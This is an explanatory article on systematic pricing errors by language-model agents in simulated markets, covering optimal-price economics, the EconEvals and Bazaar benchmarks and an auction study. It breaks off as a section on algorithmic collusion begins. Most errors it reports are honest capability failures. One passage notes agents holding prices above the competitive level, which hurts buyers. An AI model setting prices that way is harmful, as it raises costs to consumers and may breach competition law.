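# Systematic errors in the pricing and economic decisions of language model agents

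## What an optimal price is and what counts as an error

A language model agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software tools that let it take actions. A pricing agent uses such tools to set prices and sees the resulting sales, and its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Researchers test pricing agents mostly in simulated markets, where they can calculate the best price because they wrote the market's equations. The agents often come close to that price, but they sometimes miss it by a lot or miss repeatedly in the same direction. These errors can lose the principal money even if the agent is pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

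Some companies already delegate decisions of this kind. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports Delta Air Lines' announcement that generative AI determines a portion of its domestic ticket prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives two more examples, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace and the largest in China. Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. Beyond pricing, *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) cites Visa's vision of agents that buy on a customer's behalf and a plan at JPMorgan Chase to use AI in shareholder votes. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the commercial systems set prices. Keppo and colleagues ran their study in the laboratory partly because deployments are too recent to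 have produced large-scale public data.

Much of the appeal of agents is that they save effort. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to use agents that decide better than they would, and also agents that decide no better, or even somewhat worse, but take a small fraction of the effort. Whether the saved effort justifies a worse decision depends on how much that decision costs, which can be worked out with a little economics.

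### Demand, cost and the best price

A seller's demand curve gives the quantity customers buy at each price. It normally slopes down: a higher price means fewer sales. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and fixed costs, such as rent, stay the same however much the seller sells. If every unit costs the same amount c to supply, then

profit = quantity × (price − c) − fixed costs.

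The optimal price is the one that maximizes profit, given demand, costs and rivals' prices. For a seller without rivals, economists call it the monopoly price, even if the seller is as small as a lone kiosk at a railway station.

OpenStax's *9.2 How a Profit-Maximizing Monopoly Chooses Output and Price* gives the example of a drug maker that can sell four units at $900 each or five at $800. The fifth unit brings in $800, but to sell it the firm has to take $100 off each of the other four, so its marginal revenue is only $400. Its marginal cost is also $400, so the firm breaks even on it. A sixth unit would add $200 of revenue and $850 of cost, so the firm should stop at five and charge $800. In general, profit is highest where marginal revenue equals marginal cost, because below that quantity another sale adds more revenue than cost, and above it more cost than revenue.

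CORE Econ's *7.6 Setting price and quantity to maximize profit* turns the same rule into one about price:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity,

where the elasticity is the percentage of sales the seller loses when it raises the price by one percent. The textbook's car maker has a marginal cost of $14,400 and does best at $27,200, a margin of 47% of the price, which goes with an elasticity of about 2.1. Fixed costs appear nowhere in the rule. If the car maker's fixed costs go up by $1,000, every possible price earns $1,000 less than before and the best one is still $27,200. A shopkeeping agent that raises its prices because the rent went up is making a mistake, unless it was underpricing to begin with.

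To set an optimal price, a seller needs to know its marginal cost and how strongly customers react to price. It can usually look up the cost, but it has to learn the reaction from sales, which is much of what makes pricing difficult.

### A worked example

Many experiments with pricing agents use one particular market. Calvano and three co-authors used it in 2020 to study an older type of learning algorithm, and both Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer and Keppo and colleagues took over its numbers. With a single seller, the share of potential customers who buy at price p is

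share = exp((2 − p)/0.25) / (1 + exp((2 − p)/0.25)).

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the product's quality, expressed in money. The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), which represents the customer's outside option of buying nothing, valued at 0. The 0.25 sets price sensitivity, and the smaller it is, the more customers a small price rise drives away. At a price of 2, the quality offsets the price and half the customers buy. Marginal cost is 1, so profit per potential customer is (p − 1) × share.

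At a price of $1.60, about 832 of 1,000 potential customers buy. Raising the price by a cent brings in an extra $8.32 from them but loses between five and six buyers, each worth 60 cents of profit, or about $3.35 in all, so the increase raises profit. At $1.80, 690 customers buy, and another cent brings in $6.90 but loses about $6.84 of profit from departing buyers. These amounts nearly cancel, so the best price is very close to $1.80, where profit is about $0.552 per potential customer.

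| Price | Share who buy | Profit per potential customer | Loss against the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 92% | 0.37 | 34% |
| 1.60 | 83% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1.70 | 77% | 0.54 | 3% |
| 1.80 | 69% | 0.552 | – |
| 1.90 | 60% | 0.54 | 2% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 9% |
| 2.20 | 31% | 0.37 | 33% |
| 2.50 | 12% | 0.18 | 68% |

Small pricing errors reduce profit only slightly here, but large ones reduce it substantially. The profit curve is flat at its peak because the gain from charging slightly more and the loss from selling slightly less cancel out at the best price. The gap between these two effects widens as the price moves further from the best one. Near the peak, the loss as a share of the best profit is about 2.5 times the square of the pricing error, so an error of 0.10 loses about 2.5% and an error of 0.20 loses about 10%. The formula overstates the loss for larger errors because the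 profit curve levels off far from the peak. For an error of 0.40, it gives a loss of 40%, while the true figure is about a third.

The distance between an agent's price and the best price is therefore a poor measure of how much profit the agent loses. Researchers often count a price as correct if it falls within 5% of the optimum. In this market, an error of that size costs at most about 2% of profit, and the price of 1.82 that Keppo and colleagues' lone agent settled on costs less than 0.1%. An agent that charges 2.50 is 39% above the best price and loses two thirds of the profit. In markets where customers switch more readily, profit falls faster as the price moves away from the best one, so the same error costs more.

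The flat top of the profit curve also makes the best price hard to find. If each of 1,000 customers decides independently, chance alone moves sales at 1.80 up or down by about 2% from one period to the next, which is as large as the difference in profit between 1.80 and 1.90. An agent that stops searching at 1.90 loses very little profit, but one that settles on 2.20 because it mistakes a lucky week for real demand loses a third of the profit it could have made.

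Overpricing can at worst leave a seller with no sales and its fixed costs to pay, but a seller that prices below marginal cost loses money on every unit, so its losses grow as it sells more.

Economists and computer scientists use "regret" to mean the profit an agent missed compared with the best choice available to it. In the worked example, a price of 2.00 has a regret of 0.052 per potential customer. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a ratio called oracle efficiency, which is the agent's profit divided by that of an imaginary seller who knew every customer's preferences and the rivals' offers. The price of 2.00 in the worked example has an efficiency of 91%. In their own, harder market, merchants submit sealed offers to each of 24 customers. Ahmed and colleagues split regret there into profit lost by failing to win customers the agent could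 have served profitably and profit lost by charging too little to customers it won. No real seller could know everything the oracle knows, so some of the gap between an agent and the oracle comes from ignorance, and even the best possible learner would have a gap.

### Why a price above the Nash price need not be an error

When two identical sellers compete in the same market, each one's best price depends on what the other charges. If they set prices only once, the Nash price is the price at which neither would gain by changing its own price alone. Here it is about 1.47.

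If the two sellers acted as one firm, they would each charge about 1.92. This is higher than the lone seller's 1.80 because when the price of one product rises, some of the customers who stop buying it switch to the other, and a firm that owns both keeps them. Researchers call both 1.80 and 1.92 the monopoly price, so the meaning of the term depends on which market an experiment used.

At 1.47 each seller earns about 0.22 per potential customer, and at 1.92 about 0.34. If one seller charges 1.92, the other could cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 0.41 for one period. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 permanently, the seller that cut its price gains 0.07 in that period and loses 0.11 in every later one. Keppo and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler market, where two sellers can hold a price above the Nash price if both give enough weight to future profit. An agent told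 to maximize long-run profit may therefore be right, from its principal's point of view, to charge 1.80 against a rival. Agents have reached such prices in experiments. These prices hurt buyers, and competition authorities may object to them, but when a seller has rivals, a price above the Nash price is not enough to show that the agent made a mistake.

### How a pricing agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing between calls. To make it a seller, researchers run it in a loop, with one iteration per period.

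Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's version is typical. Each period, the program sends the model a fresh prompt. It opens with instructions in everyday language, chiefly that the top priority is to maximize the user's profit in the long run. It then gives the marginal cost and a price ceiling above which no customer would buy. It also contains up to 100 periods of market history (the agent's prices, sales and profits, and the rival's prices if there is one) and the contents of two files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, which the model wrote the period before. The model fills in a template with its observations, new text for both files, and a price. The program calculates sales at that price from a demand formula that the model never sees, adds them to the history, and starts the next period. A run lasts 300 periods.

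Keppo and colleagues use mostly the same parts, but their agents also receive a number for how much to value future profit, and they write a single forward-looking strategy instead of the two files. In EconEvals, the agent has to use tools to get information. It calls get_previous_pricing_data to see past prices and sales, uses other tools to read and write notes, and calls set_prices to set its prices and end the period. The agents sell one, four or ten products for 100 periods, and demand for each product drifts in a regular pattern that they have to discover. The score is the profit from the last 50 periods as a share of the maximum possible profit in those periods, so agents can experiment earlier without directly lowering their score.

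The notes help the agent find the monopoly price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran a lone GPT-4 agent twelve times with its plans and insights files intact, and it converged on that price every time. When they wiped both files between periods, only six of twelve runs converged, even though they still asked the model to fill the files in so that it had the same room to reason. Eleven runs converged when they wiped only the plans, and all twelve did when they wiped only the insights, so either file alone was nearly enough. The model could still see 100 periods of raw data, but wiping both files removed its own interpretation of the data and its ideas about what to try next.

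The same arrangement lets errors persist. If an agent writes down in period 20 that customers will not pay more than 1.50, it will read that in period 21 as an established fact and may never test a higher price. The merchants in Ahmed and colleagues' market keep a written belief about each of their 24 customers and one overall strategy. Halfway through, half of those customers change what they want without warning.

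An agent's prices also depend on chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random, to a degree that the user can usually adjust. An early difference in one price leads to different sales data, different notes and different later prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer observe that their agents' behaviour typically varies across repeated runs in the same market.

### Four kinds of error

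The simplest pricing error is to set a price above the optimal price (overpricing) or below it (underpricing). A principal should worry about systematic errors, which go in the same direction on average and so do not cancel out over repeated decisions. One bad price is little evidence of such an error. In *PrefBench* (2026), a test in which language models haggle with simulated buyers who do not reveal what they would pay, the models closed more than 99% of deals but earned far less than a simple rule for making concessions. Their error was a bias towards agreement, which a principal who looked only at the number of sales would have missed.

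Anchoring and misjudged demand can each lead an agent to set prices at the wrong level. Anchoring means giving a number more weight than it deserves because the agent saw it first or because it stands out. The ceiling in the prompt, last year's price, or a round figure could act as an anchor. Misjudging demand means assuming the wrong demand curve, though the agent may reason correctly from it.

These can be impossible to tell apart from the price alone. Suppose an agent in the worked example charges 2.00. It may have been drawn to a round number, or it may have taken the sensitivity parameter to be 0.5 when it is really 0.25, and so thought customers less sensitive to price than they are. The best price under that mistaken belief is exactly 2.00, so an agent that made no other error would charge it and lose the same 9%. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing the suggested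 number while holding demand fixed, or by asking the agent how many units it expects to sell at several prices. Changing the currency unit also helps. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 because there is no reason to assume that language models are indifferent to units. At a multiple of 3.2, the best price for a lone seller is about 5.77, and an agent drawn to round numbers would have to choose one other than 2.00.

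Run-to-run variation is the difference between decisions that the same agent makes when it gets the same task again. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, conclude that mistakes by AI agents buying on behalf of consumers leave market prices undistorted if each consumer is small and the mistakes average zero and are independent of one another. If the agents share a bias, market prices can be distorted for everyone. A single seller can lose profit from variation even when its average price is right. An agent that charges 1.60 half the time and 2.00 the other half averages 1.80, the optimal price, but loses nearly 10% of its profit in every period, because profit falls when the price is either above or below the optimum.

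For modest errors, the two losses add. An agent whose prices average 1.90 loses about 2.5% to the lean. If its prices also scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10, it loses roughly another 2.5%. A principal could ask the agent the same question ten times and charge the average of the answers, which would remove most of the loss from scatter but none of the loss from the lean.

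## Experiments with one seller and a known best price

A simulated market with a single seller gives the clearest measure of pricing skill, because there are no rivals whose responses could justify a higher price. If the agent's price differs from the best one, the agent either has not yet learned the best price or has made a mistake. Knowing how hard the best price is to learn helps distinguish the two.

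### Learning a demand curve by trying prices

The lone seller in the worked example has a best price of 1.80. If it knew only that each unit costs 1, it could charge 1.20, 1.60, 2.00 and 2.40 in its first four periods, earning profits per potential customer of 0.19, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.24. The two middle prices earn almost the same, so the best price is probably about halfway between them, and the seller would find it by trying 1.80 in the fifth period. Compared with charging 1.80 from the start, the first four trials lose less than one and a half periods' profit, which is under half a percent of the total over 300 periods.

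A seller who also knew that demand was logit, with 100 potential customers, would need only two trials. Under logit demand, the logarithm of the ratio of buyers to non-buyers falls in a straight line as the price rises. At 1.60 there are 83.2 buyers and at 2.00 there are 50, which gives logarithms of 1.6 and 0. The line therefore falls by 4 for each unit of price, so the sensitivity parameter is 1/4.

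Finding the best price takes longer when sales vary by chance, because the seller has to try each price more than once. It also takes longer when demand changes between trials, because the difference in sales then reflects both the change in price and the change in demand. Sales in the pricing markets described below don't vary by chance, so an agent that attributes a bad result to chance has misunderstood its market.

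### Tests in a market that stands still

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer treated good performance in a one-seller market as a precondition for studying an agent against rivals. They kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because it did best. With its notes intact, it found the monopoly price in all twelve runs.

In EconEvals, Fish and colleagues later gave seven models the same kind of test, to check that each could price alone before studying it with a rival. A run passes if the 10th and 90th percentiles of the agent's prices over the last 100 of 300 periods both lie within 5% of the best price. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet passed all three of their runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and generally stronger model, passed none. An agent can fail by settling on a wrong price or by still experimenting in the final periods. The pass counts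 do not show which of these happened, or whether the prices were too high or too low. Three runs per model are too few to conclude much from Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, beyond that a stronger model should not be assumed to price better.

Keppo and colleagues published the price path of a lone agent. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model trained to reason at length before answering, and told it the marginal cost but not the demand formula. The agent first priced too low, at 1.33 to 1.50. It then tried some very high prices, up to 5.00, at which almost nobody buys. By period 224 it had settled on 1.82, slightly above the best price.

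The agent's final price was excellent, but measuring only that price would leave out the profit it lost before reaching it. In this market, a price of 1.33 loses 44% of the best profit and a price of 1.50 loses 20%. Keppo and colleagues also told the agent to discount future profit by 5% a period, which puts about 64% of the total weight on the first 20 periods. Under that instruction, the early prices mattered far more than the price the agent reached in period 224.

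The model may also have seen this market before, since several published papers use the same numbers, but the long search makes simple recall unlikely. For a separate test, Keppo and colleagues chose different numbers so that the model could not rely on familiar ones.

In that test, the prompt included the demand and profit formulas, so the model only had to do the calculation. One seller offered two products, each with a quality of 4, a marginal cost of 3 and a price sensitivity of 0.1, and customers had an outside option worth 1. In 48 of 50 attempts, the model set prices within 5% of the best price.

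The 5% tolerance is far too loose in this market to show that the model's arithmetic was nearly perfect. The best price is about 3.15, so anything from 2.99 to 3.30 counts as correct. That range includes 3.00, which equals marginal cost and earns nothing, and 3.30, which loses about 40% of the best profit. Customers are so sensitive to price that the best margin is only 15 cents on a product that costs 3, so an error that is small relative to the price can be as large as the whole margin. The result shows that the model could roughly apply the formulas, but not how much profit its prices would have earned or whether they tended to be too high or too low.

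### A market that drifts

The pricing benchmark in EconEvals is harder because the best price keeps moving. The instructions tell the agent to explore thoroughly, but they don't mention that the market will change. With one product, sales in each period are

quantity = 100 × exp(a − p/α) / (1 + exp(a − p/α)),

where p is the price, a is the product's quality and α is a number that the program changes from period to period. The profit that the agent sees is

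profit = (p/α − c) × quantity,

where c is the unit cost. One can think of p as a price in a currency whose exchange rate, α, is drifting, while cost and profit are in a stable currency. Both formulas depend on the price only through p/α, so the best price is always the same multiple of α. If α falls by 1%, the best price falls by 1%, and the best quantity and the best profit stay as they were.

In some markets α rises or falls by a constant amount each period, changing by up to half its starting value over the 100 periods. In others it moves in a regular wave, swinging by a quarter to a half of its starting value in each direction.

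With four or ten products, Fish and colleagues use nested logit demand, which sorts products into categories. Each product has a strength, exp(2 × (a − p/α)), and D is the sum of the strengths in a category. A product's share of its category's sales is its strength divided by D, and the category's share of the whole market is √D / (1 + the sum of √D over all categories). Customers who abandon a product because of its price therefore switch more readily to products in the same category than to those in other categories. An agent that maximized each product's profit separately would underprice, as with the two products under one owner in the worked example.

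Fish and colleagues generated 12 markets at each level of difficulty and tested every model on the same markets. Scores are profit over the last 50 periods as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | One product | Four products | Ten products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8 | 53.2 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 69.6 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6 | 75.0 | 66.8 |
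| o4-mini | 88.2 | 74.2 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 74.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 |

With ten products, even the best model earned 28% less than the maximum profit. Fish and colleagues point out that a score of 70 on a quiz might already indicate a useful chatbot, but they think a pricing agent in an industry with thin margins might be worth using only if it reliably scored above 90 or 95. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached that range, and only when it priced a single product.

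Newer models generally did better. Fish and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten-product scores by release date and find a gain of 18 percentage points a year, with nearly the same slope at the other two levels. All eight models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, so today's models may well score higher. But release date accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among the individual ten-product results. With ten products, GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-5, although it came out earlier and does not reason at length before answering. That difference could be chance, since each level had 12 markets.

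Pricing scores also rose more slowly than scores on the other two tasks in EconEvals, which rose by 41 and 50 points a year. In one of those tasks, procurement, the agent has to choose the best set of equipment within a budget. Models that reason at length did clearly better at procurement, which Fish and colleagues attribute to the models' skill at calculation. These models had no consistent advantage in pricing, which suggests that calculation was not the main difficulty there.

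### What one market shows about misread demand

Fish and colleagues publish excerpts from the agents' notes and a sample of the sales data. Together, these contain enough numbers to reconstruct one of the single-product markets and calculate the best price in every period.

A seller who knew the two formulas could have calculated the best price and profit from the sales report for the first period of the sample alone. In that period, the agent charged 20.00 for a product with a unit cost of 1.72. It sold 24.76 units and earned a profit of 40.92, or 1.65 a unit. Adding back the cost gives p/α = 3.37, so α was 5.93. The logarithm of buyers divided by non-buyers was −1.11, so the quality a was 2.26. Profit is highest at p/α = 3.14, which gives a best price of about 18.60 and a best profit of about 41.7.

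In this market, α fell steadily, and the best price fell with it by about four cents a period. In its notes, Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated a decline of 0.04 per period and planned a price of 14.50 for period 98, when the best price was about 14.46.

GPT-5 did not adjust nearly enough. In period 81 it charged 17.38 when the best price was about 15.18, so it was overpricing by 14% and losing about 6% of the available profit. It recorded in its notes that demand had weakened, but it kept looking for the best price a few cents from the last one. In period 73 a price of 17.25 had earned 40.09, and in period 80 a price of 17.22 earned only 39.54. Profit fell because the market had moved over the seven periods in between, but GPT-5 blamed the slightly lower price and concluded that going below about 17.20 would lose more in margin than it gained in sales.

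This was a poor way to search because, by then, one period of drift reduced profit by about as much as a five-cent price rise. Comparing prices a few cents apart in different periods therefore could not separate the two effects. One trial at 15.20 would have brought profit back to almost 41.7 and shown that the price had been far too high.

A seller that found the best price in the first period of this example market and never changed it would have scored about 88. GPT-5 averaged 88.6 over its 12 one-product markets. The comparison is rough because other markets drift faster or move in waves, but a score in the high 80s need not reflect much ability to follow changes in demand.

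### Cycles, tired customers and hidden costs

The same weakness cost GPT-5 more in a market where demand rose and fell in a cycle. GPT-5 found that a price of about 12.69 sometimes earned 27.6 and sometimes only about 20. Its notes list periods 15 to 18 and 25 to 28 as disappointing. This pattern repeats every ten periods, and GPT-5 considered both a cycle and noise as explanations. It then set the price to 12.69 again because that price had earned the most so far. But the highest possible profit is the same throughout the cycle, so a seller that adjusted its price to demand could have earned 27.6 every period. In the bad periods, GPT-5's price was too high, so it sold few units and lost about a quarter of the available profit.

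Gemini 3 Pro Preview handled such a cycle much better. In one market it numbered the ten steps, identified that demand was nearly the same at step 6 on the way down and step 9 on the way up, and used a price that had worked at one to set the price at the other. Fish and colleagues report that it followed the best price closely in ten of the 12 one-product markets.

Both models sometimes assumed customer behavior that the demand formula does not include. In one market, GPT-5 decided to rotate its price between 8.53 and 8.58 so that buyers would not get tired of it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview theorized that heavy sales in one period saturate the market in the next. In EconEvals, demand depends on the current prices and the current period, not on past sales. Real customers do stock up and lose interest, so these guesses were reasonable, but neither agent needed them to explain its data.

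Another misreading comes partly from the benchmark's design. In the sample sales report, the price is 20.00, the cost 1.72 and the quantity 24.76. These figures imply a profit of about 453, but the tool reports 40.92 because the program divides the price by α before subtracting the cost, a step the agent never learns about. In one market, Gemini 3 Pro Preview concluded that each unit must carry a hidden cost of about $15. It then correctly applied the textbook rule linking margin to elasticity, but used the cost it had made up.

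An agent could also make the opposite mistake and trust its own arithmetic over the reported profit. In the market reconstructed above, it would have aimed for a first-period price of about 13.50 instead of 18.60 and lost a third of the profit that counts towards the score. Some of the missing points in the table may therefore come from confusing reports, and an agent with normal accounts might do better.

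The notes are only indirect evidence of how the models chose their prices. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they interpret the notes by assuming that what a model writes reflects why it acts. In pricing, at least, the notes are consistent with the prices.

### Too little exploration, or the wrong kind

Fish and colleagues found a reluctance to experiment, but in procurement, so it may not explain these pricing errors. Older reasoning models kept proposing purchase plans they had already tried, even though the instructions stressed exploration. Newer ones did so less. To test whether Gemini 1.5 Pro had simply misunderstood the task, the researchers told it that it had 100 attempts and, in one version, also that only its best plan would count. Neither message consistently made it explore more. How much a model explored also had no clear relation to how well it scored.

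The paper has no similar measure for pricing, because it is unclear what exploration means when the market keeps changing. GPT-5's notes suggest that counting the different prices would have missed the problem anyway. GPT-5 tried a new price in almost every period, but the prices were too close together for it to learn much.

An agent that follows the market too slowly will overprice when the best price is falling and underprice when it is rising. The EconEvals markets drift in both directions, so these errors would tend to cancel when averaged across many markets. They don't cancel within a single market that drifts steadily. For example, GPT-5's prices in periods 70 and 81 were too high for the same reason. A real seller usually operates in one market at a time, and in an economy with steady inflation, a slow agent would mostly underprice.

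### Reserve prices in an auction

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tested the same skill with auctions in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*. Language models sold items in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller chooses a reserve price, the least it will accept. If only one bid is above the reserve, the winner pays the reserve. If no bid is, the item goes unsold. The items cost the seller nothing, so the payment is all profit.

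The researchers created 40 agents from each of three models and gave each agent the age, gender and field of study of a real person from an earlier experiment. Each agent set a reserve price between 0 and 100 in each of 60 auction rounds, which had one, four, seven or ten bidders.

Intuitively, more bidders should justify a higher reserve, and people do tend to raise theirs as the number of bidders grows. Under the conditions of this experiment that is a mistake. Suppose the seller raises the reserve slightly from r. It gains if exactly one bidder values the item at more than r, because that bidder now pays more. It loses the sale if the highest bidder values the item at almost exactly r. In either case all the other bidders must be below r. Extra bidders make this less likely, but they shrink the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion, so the best reserve stays where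 it is. It satisfies

r × f(r) = 1 − F(r),

where F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at less than r, and f(r) is the corresponding density.

Feng and colleagues drew the bidders' values from one of two distributions. In one, F(v) is the cube root of v/100, which makes low values common, and the best reserve is about 42. In the other, F(v) is the cube of v/100, which makes high values common, and the best reserve is 63. These reserves are best for any number of bidders.

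| Seller | Average reserve | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |

On average, all three models and the people set their reserve prices much too low. The models earned slightly more than the people, though Feng and colleagues describe the profits as similar.

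Low reserves reduce profit so little because competing bidders usually push the price up. The average profits are close to what the distribution with many low values would produce, so most of these rounds probably used it. Under that distribution, with equal numbers of rounds for one, four, seven and ten bidders, a reserve of 20 would earn about 36.1 a round and the best reserve about 37.7, a difference of 4%. The reserve makes almost no difference with ten bidders, but a reserve of 20 loses about a fifth of the profit when there is only one, because nobody else pushes the price up.

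People's reserve prices were closer to the best one on average than the models' were, but they varied far more, and some were as high as 100, where a sale is practically impossible. The models rarely chose extreme reserves. They did slightly better than people because bidding can correct a reserve that is too low, but nothing corrects one that is too high.

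## Experiments with rival sellers

A seller with rivals has to learn what customers want and how the other sellers behave. Language model agents in this position have priced both too low and too high. In one detailed test, they won plenty of customers but charged them too little. In other markets, agents charged well above the Nash price, and sometimes more than a monopolist would.

### How Bazaar works

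Agents mostly charged too little in Bazaar, the market of 24 customers that Ahmed and colleagues built at Visa Research. One language model agent competes with three simple pricing programs for about 80 rounds. Every product has three features, called A, B and C so that the agent can't draw on knowledge of real goods. Each feature has five levels, from 0 to 4, which makes 125 possible products. In every round, each seller offers each customer one product at one price. The customer adds up what the three features are worth to it, subtracts the price, and takes the offer with the highest result.

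The agent has information about its own costs, but not about its rivals' costs or what customers value. Each sale reveals the winning seller, product and price to all sellers, but not the losing offers.

Each rival specializes in one of three features, which it can supply cheaply. It always offers the top level of that feature and none of the other two, and adjusts only its price. It starts with a $3 margin over cost for every customer. It adds between $0.50 and $1.50 after a sale and subtracts between $0.25 and $0.75 after losing one, but never goes below $1. The agent can't match a rival's cost on that rival's own feature, but it can combine features more cheaply than any rival can.

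A customer might value the five levels of every feature at $0, $2, $6, $10 and $11. The agent's best product for this customer has level 3 of every feature, which is worth $30 and costs $83.50 to supply. Bazaar leaves out the value of the basic product, so only differences between offers matter. A specialist at its lowest margin offers $11 of value for $75.80, so the agent wins the customer at any price below $94.80 and can earn up to $11.30.

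The agent's best price is $94.80, which would earn it $11.30. If it charges $88, it makes the sale but earns only $4.50, so its regret from underpricing is $6.80. If it charges $96, it loses the customer, and its regret is the full $11.30, even though the price was only $1.20 too high.

### Winning customers and earning little

Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven models, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. Nearly every version played ten runs with different random seeds. The table shows a selection.

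| Model and reasoning effort | Customers won | Margin per sale | Profit | Regret from underpricing | Regret from lost sales | Oracle efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra high | 68% | $2.39 | $2,976 | $3,628 | $2,678 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 78% | $1.83 | $2,614 | $4,264 | $1,565 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 76% | $1.38 | $1,936 | $5,058 | $1,570 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | 55% | $0.99 | $1,001 | $3,945 | $5,197 | 10% |
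| GPT-5.4, none | 36% | $0.40 | $266 | $3,054 | $7,703 | 3% |

The best agent earned 32% of the oracle's profit. It made $2.39 per sale on the customers it won, when it could have made about $5.30.

No real seller could match the oracle, but the published cost and value curves allow a fairer comparison, with a seller that knows what customers want but not what its rivals are charging. If that seller always priced just low enough to beat the lowest offers its rivals could make, using whole-dollar prices as the agents had to, it would earn about $80 a round. The best agent averaged about $39. Part of the gap is profit that any seller would lose while learning customers' preferences, but the agents had 30 rounds to learn them before anything changed.

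Profit tracked the margin per sale (a correlation of 0.99) more closely than the share of customers won (0.88). Both correlations were bound to be high, because profit is the number of sales times the margin. The margin mattered more here because it varied sixfold between the best and worst versions, while the share of customers won varied only about twofold. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of customers was ten percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but it earned less. A principal who chose between them by counting sales would have picked the wrong agent, as with the hagglers in *PrefBench*.

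Thompson Sampling, a statistical rule from 1933, also did better than many of the models. For each customer in Bazaar, it records how often each level of each feature has won and lost, and how often each of six possible margins between $1 and $12 has. From each record it works out a range of plausible win rates, which is wider when there is less data. It draws a random number from each range and picks the feature levels and the margin with the highest draws. As a result, it usually picks options with a good record but sometimes picks ones it has rarely tried.

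Thompson Sampling earned $1,426, more than six of the eleven base models. This is a poor result for those models because the agents could see their profits and were instructed to maximize them, while Thompson Sampling learned only from wins and losses. It therefore did not favor a $4 margin over a $1 margin that won slightly more often.

### What more reasoning changes

GPT-5.4 earned $266 without extended reasoning and $1,936 at high reasoning effort. Its regret from lost sales fell by four fifths, but its regret from underpricing rose from $3,054 to $5,058. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a change from "Loser" to "Underpricer".

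Regret from underpricing rose in total because GPT-5.4 won about twice as many customers at high reasoning effort, and each sale was another chance to charge too little. Per sale, this regret fell from about $4.60 to about $3.60. More reasoning therefore helped the agent a great deal in finding products that customers wanted, and somewhat in pricing them.

A smaller test showed the remaining weakness more clearly. Every customer in it valued all three features, so the agent had a cost advantage with all of them and mainly had to find out how much it could charge. GPT-5.4 at high effort won 71% of the customers at an average margin of $2.50, while Gemini 3.1 Pro won 86% at $6.59. The test had only three runs per model, but the gap in margins is large.

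Newer models weren't reliably better. At default settings, Claude Opus 4.7 had an oracle efficiency of 10%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had 30%.

### When customers change their minds

Half of the customers change their preferences without announcement, with the changes spread over rounds 31 to 40. Each swaps its preferences for two features, so a customer who cared about feature A but not B now cares about B but not A.

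By the last ten rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning these customers slightly more often than at its earlier peak. Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 percentage points below its peak, and GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 19 points below theirs. The last two had improved fastest before the change. This suggests that beliefs built on a long run of success are hard to revise, though two models are weak evidence. Thompson Sampling recovered, but took about 30 rounds, compared with five to ten for the best models.

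The agents' notes show that they noticed their losses within a few rounds but often responded in the wrong way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had won one customer in 30 of 34 rounds by offering level 4 of A and level 3 of C at $85, and had called this its "permanently locked-in optimal strategy". When the customer swapped A and B, Sonnet first cut its price by a dollar. After five losses, it concluded that its rivals must have lower costs. It went back to the old product at the lowest price it was allowed to charge, and lost all 35 rounds after the change.

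Sonnet could have solved this by moving the four levels from A to B. Its costs are the same for all three features, so this customer would have received the same value as before at the same cost. Sonnet mistook a change in tastes for a pricing problem. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when demand drifted in EconEvals.

GPT-5.3 did experiment after losing a customer, but only with products that had a single feature. In five runs, it never tried the combination of features that had become the best. Claude Opus 4.5 dismissed its first loss, saying, "One data point doesn't warrant abandoning a 21-win streak." That was reasonable, since rivals change their prices partly at random and one loss is weak evidence that preferences have changed. It began to consider that possibility three rounds later.

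### High prices that pay

Agents in other markets have charged too much relative to the Nash price, though some of these prices were good for the principal. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market from the worked example, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.92.

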